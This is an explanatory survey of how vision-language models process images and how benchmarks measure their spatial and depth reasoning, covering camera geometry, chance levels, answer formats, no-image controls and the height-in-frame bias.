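# Spatial and Multi-Step Visual Reasoning in Vision-Language Models: Documented Limits and What They Mean for AI Judges

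## How a vision-language model takes in a picture, and what the picture leaves out

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read forms and operate computer screens. Developers also use them as judges, to score, reward or monitor another system, such as a robot or an image generator. Many of these uses depend on spatial facts, such as which of two objects is nearer, whether one would fit past another, or what somebody standing elsewhere could see. A VLM must infer these facts from a flat picture, and current models get many of them wrong.

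### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reading Images Like Texts*. This section uses the example of a 768 × 768 pixel picture given to Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model of its family.

The software first cuts the picture into square patches. In Qwen3-VL-2B, each patch is 16 pixels on a side, according to the configuration comparison in *ReLoop-UME* (2026), so a 768 × 768-pixel picture yields 48 × 48 = 2,304 patches. The software then arranges the patches in one sequence, row by row, from left to right and top to bottom.

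The vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. In each of the encoder's layers, a mechanism called attention updates every patch's list with information from the other patches. Li and colleagues traced the process in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, by translating the numbers at each layer into the nearest words. Over 50 photographs, words for local attributes such as "fur" or "yellow" became more frequent up to about the fifteenth layer. After that, names of whole objects such as "bear" took their place.

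A small network called the connector then converts the encoder's output into image tokens. In Qwen3-VL, the connector compresses each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring patches into one image token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The example picture becomes 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. The language model receives these tokens, rather than the pixels themselves, together with the words of the question, and writes its answer one piece of text at a time.

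Some models feed the picture into the language model more than once. In addition to the copy at the input, Qwen3-VL takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model, a design known as DeepStack. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which copy affects the model's answers by recolouring one object in one copy only. In the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring the object in the input copy changed 65–74% of the answers about it, and recolouring it in the later copies changed none. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring the input copy changed 5% of the answers and recolouring the later copies changed 63%. Models that share a design can therefore use the picture quite differently.

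OpenAI and Anthropic publish less about the insides of their models, but their developer guides give the patch sizes. OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives 28 × 28 for Claude. Both companies shrink pictures that exceed a limit, and how much can depend on a setting. A photograph of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels reaches GPT-6 Astra as 4,096 patches at the "original" detail level, 2,500 at "high" and 256 at "low". An object 200 pixels wide in that photograph shrinks to 50 pixels at "low", which is less than two patches.

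### What happens to position

Lining the patches up in a sequence separates vertical neighbours. In a grid 24 tokens wide, the token to the right of another comes one place later, but the token directly below it comes 24 places later. The last token of one row and the first token of the next are adjacent in the sequence, although they are at opposite edges of the picture. Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* that this flattening discards two-dimensional structure that spatial reasoning needs.

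That description is too strong for most models, because they restore position information. One method, absolute position encoding, adds a learned list of numbers to each patch according to its place in the sequence. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) points out that when all pictures have the same size, each place in the sequence corresponds to the same spot in the picture, so a one-dimensional table of these lists can still encode rows and columns. When Li and colleagues plotted LLaVA-1.5-7B's learned table in two dimensions, the entries fell into distinct rows and columns.

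Pictures of varying size need another method. The Qwen encoders use two-dimensional rotary position embedding, which works inside the attention mechanism. Attention compares a list of numbers from one patch (the query, q) with a list from another (the key, k). The embedding rotates one part of each list by an angle proportional to the patch's column and another part by an angle proportional to its row. In the smallest case, which Li and colleagues write out, the comparison comes to

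score = Re[ qₓkₓ\* e^(i(m₁ − n₁)θ) + q_y k_y\* e^(i(m₂ − n₂)θ) ]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the column and row of one patch, n₁ and n₂ are those of the other, θ is a fixed constant, Re takes the real part, and the asterisk marks a complex conjugate. The patches' positions enter the formula only through the differences m₁ − n₁ and m₂ − n₂, so two patches three columns apart in the same row have the same positional relation wherever they lie in the picture.

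The language model also needs to receive each image token's position. *OMEGA* (2025) describes how numbering the tokens in a single sequence loses their row and column, while giving each token a pair of indices keeps them. Qwen3-VL gives each token three indices: time (for video), height and width.

Experiments confirm that image tokens preserve the order of objects in a picture. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, trained probes on image tokens as they left the connector. A probe is a small model trained to extract a fact from another model's internal numbers. After training on 90 pictures of three objects in a row or a column, the probes identified each object's place in the order almost perfectly on 30 new pictures. Even tokens from the empty background carried this information, in strips that lined up with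 the objects.

Order is less precise than exact location. Anthropic calls the coordinates that Claude returns approximate, and OpenAI warns that its models struggle with tasks such as identifying chess positions. The indices also cover only rows, columns and time, not distance from the camera, so a VLM has to infer distance from what the patches show.

### Why one picture fits many scenes

The camera has already removed distance before the model receives anything. In the simplest account of a camera, the pinhole model, light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through one small hole onto the sensor. Fleet, Hertzmann and Estrada (2017), in *Camera Models*, derive the size of the image from similar triangles. For an object that faces the camera,

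pixel width = focal length in pixels × real width / distance

The focal length is the distance from the hole to the sensor, measured here in pixels, and a longer focal length magnifies the picture. With a focal length of 800 pixels, an object 1 m wide and 4 m away spans 800 × 1 / 4 = 200 pixels. An object 1.5 m wide and 8 m away spans 800 × 1.5 / 8 = 150 pixels, so it looks smaller even though it is larger.

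Working back from a picture to the sizes and distances in the scene is harder. An object that spans 200 pixels could be 1 m wide and 4 m away, 0.5 m wide and 2 m away, or 2 m wide and 8 m away. If every length in a scene doubled, including the camera's height above the floor, the picture would stay the same, which is why a photograph of a good model railway can pass for one of a real railway.

The focal length is usually missing too. Cameras often store it in the image file's metadata, but Anthropic states that Claude receives no metadata, and OpenAI states that its models do not process any. Resizing also changes the focal length in pixels. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide gives the example of a 1,920 × 1,080 screenshot that some Claude models receive at 1,456 × 819. The same reduction would cut a photograph's focal length from 800 pixels to about 607 and shrink the 200-pixel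 object to about 152.

Perspective also makes equal areas of a picture cover different amounts of ground. In *CueClash*, a test built from computer-rendered scenes, Dan (2026) laid a grid of equal squares over one picture and calculated how much ground two of them covered. The far square covered 2.94 square units and the near one 0.32, a ninefold difference. In the same scene, a cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap between two other objects is 60 pixels wide, so the cube looks far too wide to pass through. It looks that way because it is nearer the camera than the gap is. On the ground, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube fits easily.

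Finally, a picture leaves out the backs of objects and whatever stands behind them. *Single-View Geometry*, a chapter of University of Illinois course material, explains that only the nearest object along a ray of light is visible.

### The cues that indicate depth

People still judge depth well in ordinary photographs, because the pictures contain indirect evidence of it. The figures below assume the same focal length of 800 pixels and a level camera 1.5 m above a flat floor.

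- Height in the frame: the nearer an object stands, the lower in the picture it meets the floor. The point of contact lies 300 pixels below the horizon at 4 m and 150 pixels below it at 8 m. The cue fails for a lamp that hangs from the ceiling or a box on a shelf.
- Apparent size: a person 1.7 m tall who spans 340 pixels stands 4 m away. This works only if the viewer knows the real size.
- Occlusion: an object that hides part of another is the nearer of the two where they overlap. Occlusion gives an order and no distance.
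- Shadow: a shadow that touches a ball places the ball on the floor, while a gap between them places it in the air.
- Texture: tiles, gravel and grass look finer and denser with distance.
- A second view: when the camera moves 10 cm sideways, an object at 4 m shifts by 20 pixels in the picture and one at 8 m by 10. A viewer who knows the focal length and how far the camera moved can calculate the distance in metres. Two eyes supply this evidence all the time, but a single photograph has none of it.

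Height in the frame and apparent size are 2-D cues, features of the flat picture that usually but not always indicate the 3-D fact. Dan tested simple pixel rules, such as judging the taller of two objects by its height in pixels, against the truth in randomly arranged scenes. The rules agreed with the truth 82–99% of the time for statements about which object is taller, whether objects touch, whether one lies between two others and whether one fits through a gap. A model can do well on ordinary photographs by using such rules without understanding the 3-D scene.

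### The abilities under test

Researchers test several skills under the name of spatial reasoning, and a model can have one without another.

Depth and layout concern where things are. Depth order is which of two objects is nearer the camera, and metric depth is an object's distance from the camera in units such as metres. Layout is the positions and sizes of objects in the scene itself, as a map would show them. An everyday question about depth and layout is "Will the pram fit between those two parked cars?"

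Viewpoint and perspective concern where the observer is. A viewpoint change is a change of camera position while the scene stays the same. A model that handles it recognises the same room in two photographs taken from different corners. Perspective taking means working out what is visible, or how things are arranged, from a position other than the camera's. For example, a model might be shown a photograph taken from the pavement and asked whether the lorry driver can see the cyclist.

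In multi-step visual reasoning, each step needs information from the image or from an imagined change to it. For example, answering "Where do I change trains on this map, and how many stops are left after that?" requires looking at the map several times, and a mistake in the first step carries into the later ones.

### How to read a score

An accuracy score means little without the chance level, the score that random guessing would earn. The chance level is 50% for true-or-false statements and 25% for questions with four options, so a score of 61% is 22% of the way from chance to a perfect score in the first format and 48% in the second. In *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (NeurIPS 2024), Wang, Ming and colleagues marked the chance level on their charts of accuracy on maps, mazes and grids. Most of the VLMs they tested, such as LLaVA-1.6, scored close to it when they had only the picture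 to work from.

A model can score at chance without guessing. Dan balanced the CueClash statements so that the 2-D cue is right on exactly half of them, which means a model that always follows the cue would score 50% even though its errors are systematic. A model can also score above chance without using the picture, so careful studies add a no-image control, the same test given without the picture.

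The human baseline is the score people get on the same questions. Unclear pictures and wrong answer keys lower people's scores too, so the baseline shows how much of a model's shortfall comes from those flaws. The baseline depends on who answered and under what conditions. A few researchers with unlimited time will score higher than hurried crowd workers.

Some tests require an answer longer than one letter or word, such as a full route or the contents of every cell in a grid. Under exact match, an answer counts as right only if every part is right. If a model gets each part right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a five-part answer fully right only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Random guessing also scores close to zero, so a low exact-match score is not comparable to a low multiple-choice score.

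Many current models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Each provider defines its own levels, so "low" at one company may not match "low" at another. In Dan's study, low effort means each provider's low setting, high effort means a budget of 16,384 reasoning tokens, and several other models ran at their provider's default. The Qwen Team instead releases separate "thinking" and "non-thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL. In the three-part design, extra reasoning adds text but doesn't change the image tokens, unless the developer also gives the model a way to look again, such as the zoom tool that Dan gave Claude Opus 5.5 in one condition.

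## What a benchmark score shows about spatial ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Two benchmark studies from autumn 2026 give opposite impressions of the model GPT-6 Astra. It matched people at two-dimensional spatial reasoning in one study, but in the other it got just over half of the questions right, while people got more than nine in ten right.

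### Near-human scores on existing benchmarks

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six general-purpose models with people and with specialised vision models, drawing on 55 existing benchmarks. Every model received the same pictures and instructions and ran at the strongest reasoning setting that suited the task. The September results for spatial tasks were as follows.

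| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Other five models | People | Specialised or earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-D spatial reasoning (%) | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | 95.8 | – |
| 3-D and multi-view reasoning (%) | 89.6 | 66.8–77.2 | 94.1 | – |
| 3-D visual grounding (%) | 73.8 | 48.1–63.1 | 95.0 | 46.5 |
| 3-D object detection (average precision) | 17.3 | 6.6–13.8 | – | 16.8 |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.82–1.29 | – | 0.44 |
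| 3-D reconstruction (error, lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.72–1.96 | – | 0.61 |

The other five models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. None came within six points of people in two dimensions or within 16 points in three, so only one model had near-human results.

Astra falls further behind when a task requires exact geometry. In 3-D visual grounding, a model reads a description of an object and places a three-dimensional box around it. The scoring is lenient, since the overlap between the model's box and the correct box needs to be only 25% of the volume the two boxes cover together. Astra still scored 21 points below people, although it easily beat the earlier model. In depth estimation, a model predicts the distance to each point in a picture, and its error is the average mistake relative to the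 true distance. Astra's error was 43% larger than that of a specialised depth model. In reconstruction, where a model rebuilds the shape of a scene from several pictures, Astra's error was 2.3 times as large.

Object detection is an exception. Rasheed and colleagues write that Astra approaches the specialised 3-D detector, but in their table Astra is slightly ahead.

The benchmarks in the study include MindCube-Tiny, OmniSpatial, VisFactor and MMSI-Bench for spatial reasoning, Anywhere3Dv2 for 3-D grounding, Omni3D for 3-D detection, and DIODE and ETH3D for depth and geometry. Some scores combine several benchmarks or use only selected questions from them, so a model can score well overall and still do poorly on one part.

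The human scores come from the reports that accompanied each benchmark. Different people produced them under different conditions, and nobody took the whole test alongside the models. Astra's lead of 0.2 points in two dimensions is too small to be meaningful. Even with 1,000 questions, a score of 96% would have a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points.

### Large gaps on everyday scenes

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) reported much lower scores in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* in October. Their benchmark, a joint project of Scale AI and the start-up Elorian, has 522 questions about 288 photographs and 234 videos. One question is whether a diver can see a particular black fish. Another is whether the letter T on a shop sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. Astra answered that it would, because the two were vertically aligned, but they line up only in the picture, and in the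 real scene the T would miss.

Models answer in their own words. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, compares each answer with a reference answer and a list of required points, and marks it right only if it contains every point. Twenty people who answered under the same conditions scored 93.1%. Astra scored 53.6% at its highest reasoning setting, with a margin of error of 4.1 points, and most of the 25 models scored below 40%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since topped the Scale Labs leaderboard with 55.4%, but the two models' margins of error overlap.

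Only 176 of the questions concern physical and spatial matters. The rest are about social situations, causes and patterns. Astra also scored well below people on the physical and spatial questions (53.6% against 94.9%), so the mix of topics doesn't explain the gap.

A model that ranks higher overall can also be worse at a particular skill. One group of questions is about what a person or object in the scene could reach. Astra got 22% of these right at its highest setting, while Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks below it overall, got 59%. Both figures are rough because there are only 27 questions, but a user who needed this skill would be unwise to choose a model by its total score.

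### How both results can hold

The two studies used different kinds of question. Guo and colleagues wanted questions about what a scene implies, so their reviewers rejected any question that could be answered by zooming in on the picture. They also rejected questions that needed calculation or expert knowledge. Of 3,466 questions, 522 passed all three rounds of review. The test therefore leaves out much of what current models do well, such as reading text.

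The review also favoured people, because reviewers kept a question only if they all agreed on the answer, which removed questions that people would have disputed. This is unlikely to account for a gap of 40 points, but the human score of 93.1% may be higher than people would get on spatial questions in general.

Benchmarks also differ in answer format. According to the benchmark comparison in *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026), OmniSpatial consists of multiple-choice and two-option questions, where a model can gain points by guessing. Guessing is less likely to succeed when a model must give a free answer.

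Training may also affect scores. When OmniSpatial appeared in 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 56.33%. Developers have since had time to tune their models on public benchmarks of this kind, and some of the questions may have entered training data. Guo and colleagues wrote new questions, but they acknowledge that models may already have been trained on some of the pictures and videos. It is unclear how much such exposure raises scores.

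Despite these differences, the results all show Astra doing better when it can answer a question from the flat image alone than when it must work out where things are in the scene. The gap in 3-D grounding and the mistake about the falling letter both fit this pattern. However, its score of 89.6% in 3-D and multi-view reasoning suggests that the weakness is partial.

### Whether models fail to see or fail to reason

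Guo and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 assign one main cause to each of 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. Some press coverage presented the result as showing that models reason well but see badly. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал*, blamed machine vision for 94% of the errors.

The original breakdown does not support counting 94% of the errors as perceptual. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% to errors of perception, such as mistaking one person for another or misjudging which way something faces or how big it is. They attributed the other 41% to what they call latent inference, which covers information that the picture only implies, such as a person's intention or a quantity hidden behind an obstacle.

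The boundary between perception and reasoning is also debatable. In about 9% of the errors, the model mistakes an overlap in the picture for an alignment in the scene, as with the falling letter. Guo and colleagues classify these as perception errors. But a model could locate both objects perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion about depth, which would be a reasoning error.

The labels are also open to doubt because of how they were made. Claude Opus 5 worked from the question, the reference answer and the wrong answer, and the description of the procedure mentions neither the picture nor the tested model's reasoning. In the diver example, Astra answered that the fish was in front of the diver, with a clear line of sight between them, but the diver is swimming away from the fish. The wrong answer doesn't show whether Astra misread the diver's direction or saw it and failed to take it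 into account.

When at least five models failed a question, Claude Opus 5, which labelled the cause of each failure, typically assigned the same cause to 80% of them. Guo and colleagues conclude that different models share the same weaknesses. They may be right, but some of the agreement could have arisen because Claude saw the same question and reference answer each time.

A second experiment offers better evidence because it changed what the models could do. Guo and colleagues gave two Claude models and two GPT models software tools for cropping, enlarging and re-sampling the pictures and videos. Failures fell from 944 to 759. Missed cues fell from 154 to 110, but cases of mistaking an overlap for an alignment fell only from 102 to 101. Enlarging a picture can reveal a small detail, but it adds no information about depth. The Claude models also used at least 12 times as much reasoning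 with the tools as without them, which may explain some of the improvement.

In one case, using tools led Claude Opus 5 to a wrong answer. The question was where a light bulb hanging above a man's head would land if it fell. Without tools, the model correctly answered all three times that the bulb would land behind him. With tools, the model measured the bulb's position, drew a vertical line down the picture and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. The measurement was precise, but it did not show how far behind him the bulb was.

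Researchers have raised the same issue about ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles that people find easy and models find hard. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) hypothesizes that people do better on ARC mainly because the puzzles suit human vision. If so, a low score on a reasoning test may reflect what the model failed to see.

### Answers given without the picture

Models can score well on visual benchmarks without seeing the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and gave the questions to four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without telling them the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had achieved with the images. They often described the missing image in detail and based their answer on the description.

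That percentage can mislead because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 50% on four-option questions with the picture. Without the picture, random guessing would earn 25%, so the model would keep half of its accuracy even if it learned nothing from the wording. If it scored 40% without the picture, it would keep 80% of its accuracy but only 60% of its lead over chance (15 out of 25 points).

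Another experiment by Asadi and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On questions outside its training set, the model beat the leading VLMs and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It must have relied on patterns in the questions and answer options.

None of the six benchmarks is mainly about space, so the 70–80% figure doesn't carry over to spatial tests. Guo and colleagues did run a no-image control on their own benchmark. Astra's score dropped from 53.6% to 6.6% overall, and from 53.6% to 5.5% on the physical and spatial questions, so most of its success depends on the pictures and videos.

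However, Guo and colleagues may have lowered Astra's no-image score by telling it not to guess and to admit when it lacked information. GPT-5.1 scored much lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. A no-image control should therefore use exactly the same instructions as the main test, or it may underestimate how much a model can score without the image.

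The control can show that a question is answerable without the image, but not whether a model ignored the image when it had one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this point and instead compares each model's answers with and without the image. Matching answers are a reason to suspect that the model ignored the image, but a model that used it could also arrive at the answer it would have guessed.

### Multiple choice and open answers

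Wasi and colleagues tested how much the answer format matters. Their benchmark, SpatiaLab, has 1,400 questions about cluttered real-world pictures, with 21 objects on average. Each question has a multiple-choice version with four options and an open-ended version. InternVL3.5-72B had the best model score on the multiple-choice version, 54.93%, compared with 87.57% for people. GPT-5-mini had the best model score on the open-ended version, 40.93%, compared with 64.93% for people. These models date from 2025 and are no longer among the strongest, but the comparison between formats is still useful.

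Lucky guesses explain part of the drop. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its multiple-choice score will be

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

Solving for k gives the open score to expect if guessing were the only difference between the formats.

| | Multiple choice (%) | Expected open score (%) | Actual open score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.29 | 39.1 | 40.93 |
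| InternVL3.5-72B | 54.93 | 39.9 | 23.36 |
| People | 87.57 | 83.4 | 64.93 |

Guessing explains all of GPT-5-mini's drop from multiple choice to open answers. InternVL3.5-72B lost 16 points more than guessing explains, perhaps because it can often recognise a correct answer that it could not produce. The two models score almost the same in multiple choice but 17 points apart in open answers, so which one looks better depends on the format.

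Without answer options, people's scores fell 18 points more than guessing would explain, and removing the options can't have made them worse at seeing. Some of the open questions probably allow several reasonable answers, or the judge model rejected answers it should have accepted. Wasi and colleagues' judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the majority of human graders on 88% of answers. The same problems presumably affect the models' scores on open questions. People scored only 50.19% on open questions about depth and occlusion, so a model that got half of them right would match human performance.

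Training can also raise a score in one format while barely changing it in the other. Wasi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its multiple-choice score rose by 11 points and its open score by one. This suggests that the model learned more about choosing between options than about space. The evidence is weak, though, because the model's scores before this training (25.63% and 34.40%) are far from its scores in the main results (41.43% and 12.93%). The choice of questions probably doesn't explain so large a difference.

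### Asking the same thing in different words

"The mug is in front of the vase" and "the vase is behind the mug" describe the same arrangement. A model that has worked out the arrangement should accept both statements or reject both. If it accepts one and rejects the other, one of its answers is right by luck or because of the wording.

Ordinary accuracy does not reveal such contradictions. Suppose a model judges 80% of statements correctly, and the statements come in equivalent pairs. If its errors always occur on both statements in a pair, it gets both right in 80% of the pairs. If it never gets both wrong, it gets both right in only 60%. Random guessing scores 50% on single statements and 25% on pairs.

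Google built a consistency benchmark, which it announced in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. It measures whether a model can answer 544 elementary text and image questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time. It covers 20 basic abilities, so it isn't a spatial test, but the same method would work for one.

Repeating a question word for word is a simpler check. When Guo and colleagues asked Astra each of their questions three times without the picture, it answered 67 correctly at least once but only four correctly all three times. But consistency alone is weak evidence of spatial ability, because a model that always judges nearness by height in the frame will give the same wrong answer about a hanging lamp every time.

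### Controls for a spatial test

A benchmark score is better evidence of spatial ability if the test includes the following controls.

- A no-image run under the main test's instructions, with the chance level reported beside it. If the benchmark has public training questions, a text-only model trained on them will show how much the wording gives away.
- Balanced 2-D cues, such as Dan used in CueClash. A no-image run can't detect a model that looks at the picture but reads only its flat features.
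- Open answers as well as multiple choice, with a human baseline for each. The people who supply the baseline should have had no part in choosing the questions.
- Equivalent statements in pairs, with credit only when both answers are right.
- Separate questions about what the model saw. In the diver example, a tester could first ask which way the diver is facing. The tester could also state the direction in the question. If the model then answered correctly, the original error probably lay in perception.
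- Enough questions for each skill. At a score near 50%, 27 questions give a margin of about 19 points either way, and 400 give about five.
- A record of the reasoning setting and of any tools. On the 388 questions that Guo and colleagues used for their tool experiment, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.8% in a single attempt and 51.3% with tools.

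## Depth: which object is nearer, and how far away it is

Current VLMs are much better at judging depth order (which of two objects is nearer) than metric depth (how far away each one is). Three recent models pick the nearer object at least 95% of the time on one widely used set of photographs, but general-purpose models still make large errors when they estimate distances.

### Right order, wrong distances

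Suppose three objects stand 2, 4 and 8 m from the camera, and a model estimates their distances as 1, 1.5 and 2 m. The model would correctly identify the nearer object in every pair, but its estimates would be too short by 50%, 62.5% and 75%.

The usual measure of such errors is the absolute relative error, or AbsRel:

AbsRel = average of |estimated distance − true distance| / true distance

The error in the example is 0.625, close to the 0.63 that Rasheed and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.44 for a specialised depth model. A model can therefore have an error this large and still get the depth order entirely right.

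Some tests multiply all of a model's estimates by one factor before scoring them, because a single picture could show scenes of many different sizes. Multiplying the estimates above by 8/3 gives 2.67, 4 and 5.33 m, and the error falls to 0.22. The remaining error arises because the model placed the far part of the scene too close relative to the near part. If the estimates had been 1, 2 and 4 m, rescaling would have removed the error. A low error after rescaling therefore doesn't show that a model can judge distances in metres.

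Good distance estimates can also give the wrong order. If two objects are 4.0 and 4.2 m away and a model estimates 4.2 and 4.1 m respectively, both estimates are within 5% of the truth, but the order is reversed. An order test is harder when the objects in each pair are at similar distances. In CueClash, Dan kept only pairs in which one object was at least 15% farther away than the other.

Researchers use four main kinds of test.

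| Test | What the model provides | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two marked points or named objects | Which is nearer | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
| Question about one distance | A number in metres | Relative error, or share of answers within a tolerance |
| Depth map | A distance for every pixel | AbsRel, or share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the truth |
| Map drawn from above | A position for every object | Rank correlation for order, depth-to-width ratio for proportion |

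### Depth-order scores since 2024

BLINK, a benchmark from 2024, turned 14 established computer-vision tasks into multiple-choice questions. In its relative-depth task, the picture has marked points and the model must say which is closest to the camera. Because the points are marked, the model doesn't have to find an object from its name.

*Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on 124 of these questions. Molmo-7B, an open model from September 2024, scored 78.2%. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from 2025, scored 84.7%, as did RoboRefer-2B, a small model trained for robotics. The 95% intervals are wide (70–85% for Molmo and 77–90% for the other two), so the test hardly separates these models. Rasheed and colleagues also used BLINK in their study of GPT-6 Astra, but they report one score per capability and none for relative depth alone.

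The 3-D part of another benchmark, CV-Bench, has 600 photographs in which the model must say which of two marked objects is closer. Dan reports 98.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 95.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 95.0% for GPT-5.5. Qwen3-VL-4B, small enough to run on a single graphics card, scored 95.8%. Models of such different sizes score almost the same, so the test has little room left to show progress.

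Depth is harder to judge in cluttered scenes. Wasi and colleagues tested models on SpatiaLab's 259 multiple-choice questions about depth and occlusion, where chance is 25%. GPT-5-mini scored 54.8% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.2%. These scores can't be compared directly with those on CV-Bench, because both models are old and the category mixes questions about depth order with questions about hidden objects.

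### When the higher object is not the farther one

High scores on photographs may come from the height cue alone, since the farther of two objects on a floor meets it higher in the picture. For a level camera above a flat floor,

pixels below the horizon = focal length in pixels × camera height / distance

Min and colleagues tested whether VLMs rely on the rule that objects higher in a picture are farther away. They compared the vertical centres of the two objects in each question, and called the question "consistent" if the farther object was higher and "counter" if it was lower. If the centres differed by less than 5% of the picture's height, they counted the question as ambiguous.

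Existing benchmarks contain few exceptions to the rule that the object lower in the image is nearer. In EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of indoor scenes, the rule gave the right answer to 81% of the 1,206 depth questions and the wrong answer to 11%. In CV-Bench, the shares were 61% and 11%. A program that always chose the lower object would score 85% on CV-Bench if the ambiguous questions were left out.

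Min and colleagues tested three small open models (Molmo-7B, NVILA-Lite-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B), versions of each with extra spatial training, RoboRefer-2B and Qwen3-VL-235B. They also built SpatialTunnel, a set of 3,072 rendered pictures of a square tunnel with two objects on its floor, walls or ceiling. The farther object appears higher in the picture when the objects are on the floor and lower when they are on the ceiling. Moving the objects around the tunnel therefore changes their height in the picture without changing how far away they are. The team also tested GPT-5.2, with and without reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on SpatialTunnel.

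| Accuracy on consistent / counter questions (%) | EmbSpatial-Bench | CV-Bench | SpatialTunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 / 34.9 | 93.1 / 75.4 | 71.8 / 43.4 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 / 27.1 | 74.4 / 40.0 | 51.0 / 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 / 32.6 | 75.5 / 55.4 | 65.3 / 34.2 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0 / 59.7 | 98.9 / 95.4 | 95.6 / 87.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 / 41.7 | 98.1 / 90.8 | 95.8 / 90.9 |
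| GPT-5.2, default | – | – | 67.3 / 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | – | – | 98.0 / 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 90.5 / 93.3 |

Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on the counter questions. The test with the largest gap varied by model. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the gap was only 5 points on SpatialTunnel but 32 on EmbSpatial-Bench. EmbSpatial-Bench's depth questions have four options, so guessing would score 25% there, compared with 50% on the other two tests. CV-Bench has only 65 counter questions, of which RoboRefer got about three wrong, so the small gaps there for RoboRefer and Qwen3-VL-235B are uncertain.

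Min and colleagues write that the bias intensifies as spatial training data grows, but their results are mixed. With two million training examples, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's gap on EmbSpatial-Bench grew from 22 to 37 points, while NVILA-Lite-2B's gap on CV-Bench shrank from 34 to 3. A gap can also shrink because a model gets worse. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's gap on CV-Bench fell from 20 to 8 points because its accuracy on consistent questions dropped from 75.5% to 62.0%, while its accuracy on counter questions barely changed.

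The split by vertical centres also has a weakness, because it can class a question as counter even when the floor rule gives the right answer. Take a level camera 1.5 m above the floor with a focal length of 800 pixels. A wardrobe 2.2 m tall and 4 m away has its base 300 pixels below the horizon and its centre 80 pixels below. A ball 20 cm wide and 6 m away touches the floor 200 pixels below the horizon, and its centre is 187 pixels below. The ball is farther away but its centre is lower in the image, so this would be a counter question. The floor rule still works, because the wardrobe's base is lower than the ball's. Some counter questions may therefore test whether a model looks at an object's base or its middle.

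Dan avoided this problem by splitting the CV-Bench photographs by whether the object whose box had the lower bottom edge was nearer or farther. It was farther in 88 of the 600 photographs. Those 88, 15% of the set, accounted for 60–82% of the errors by Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models' accuracy was 10 to 22 points lower on them than on the rest.

SpatialTunnel removes the height cue, but an object farther along any surface of the tunnel usually appears closer to the centre of the picture. A model could use this related cue to score well without working out distances.

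### Other cues, and how height enters the answer

Apparent size can mislead models too. In a second version of SpatialTunnel, Min and colleagues kept the distances fixed but enlarged the farther object and shrank the nearer one. The average probability given to the right answer fell from 0.89 to 0.64 for the Molmo version trained on two million examples, but only from 0.80 to 0.74 for RoboRefer. It hardly changed for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but that model was near chance throughout. Dan found no reliable effect of apparent size on how the three newer commercial models judged depth order, either in rendered scenes or on CV-Bench.

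Min and colleagues also looked for a link between height and distance inside the open models. They asked each question twice with the two objects swapped, for example "Is A to the left or right of B?" and "Is B to the left or right of A?", and recorded how the model's internal numbers changed. Averaging these changes gave one direction for each relation, such as "above" or "far". They then calculated

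entanglement = ¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

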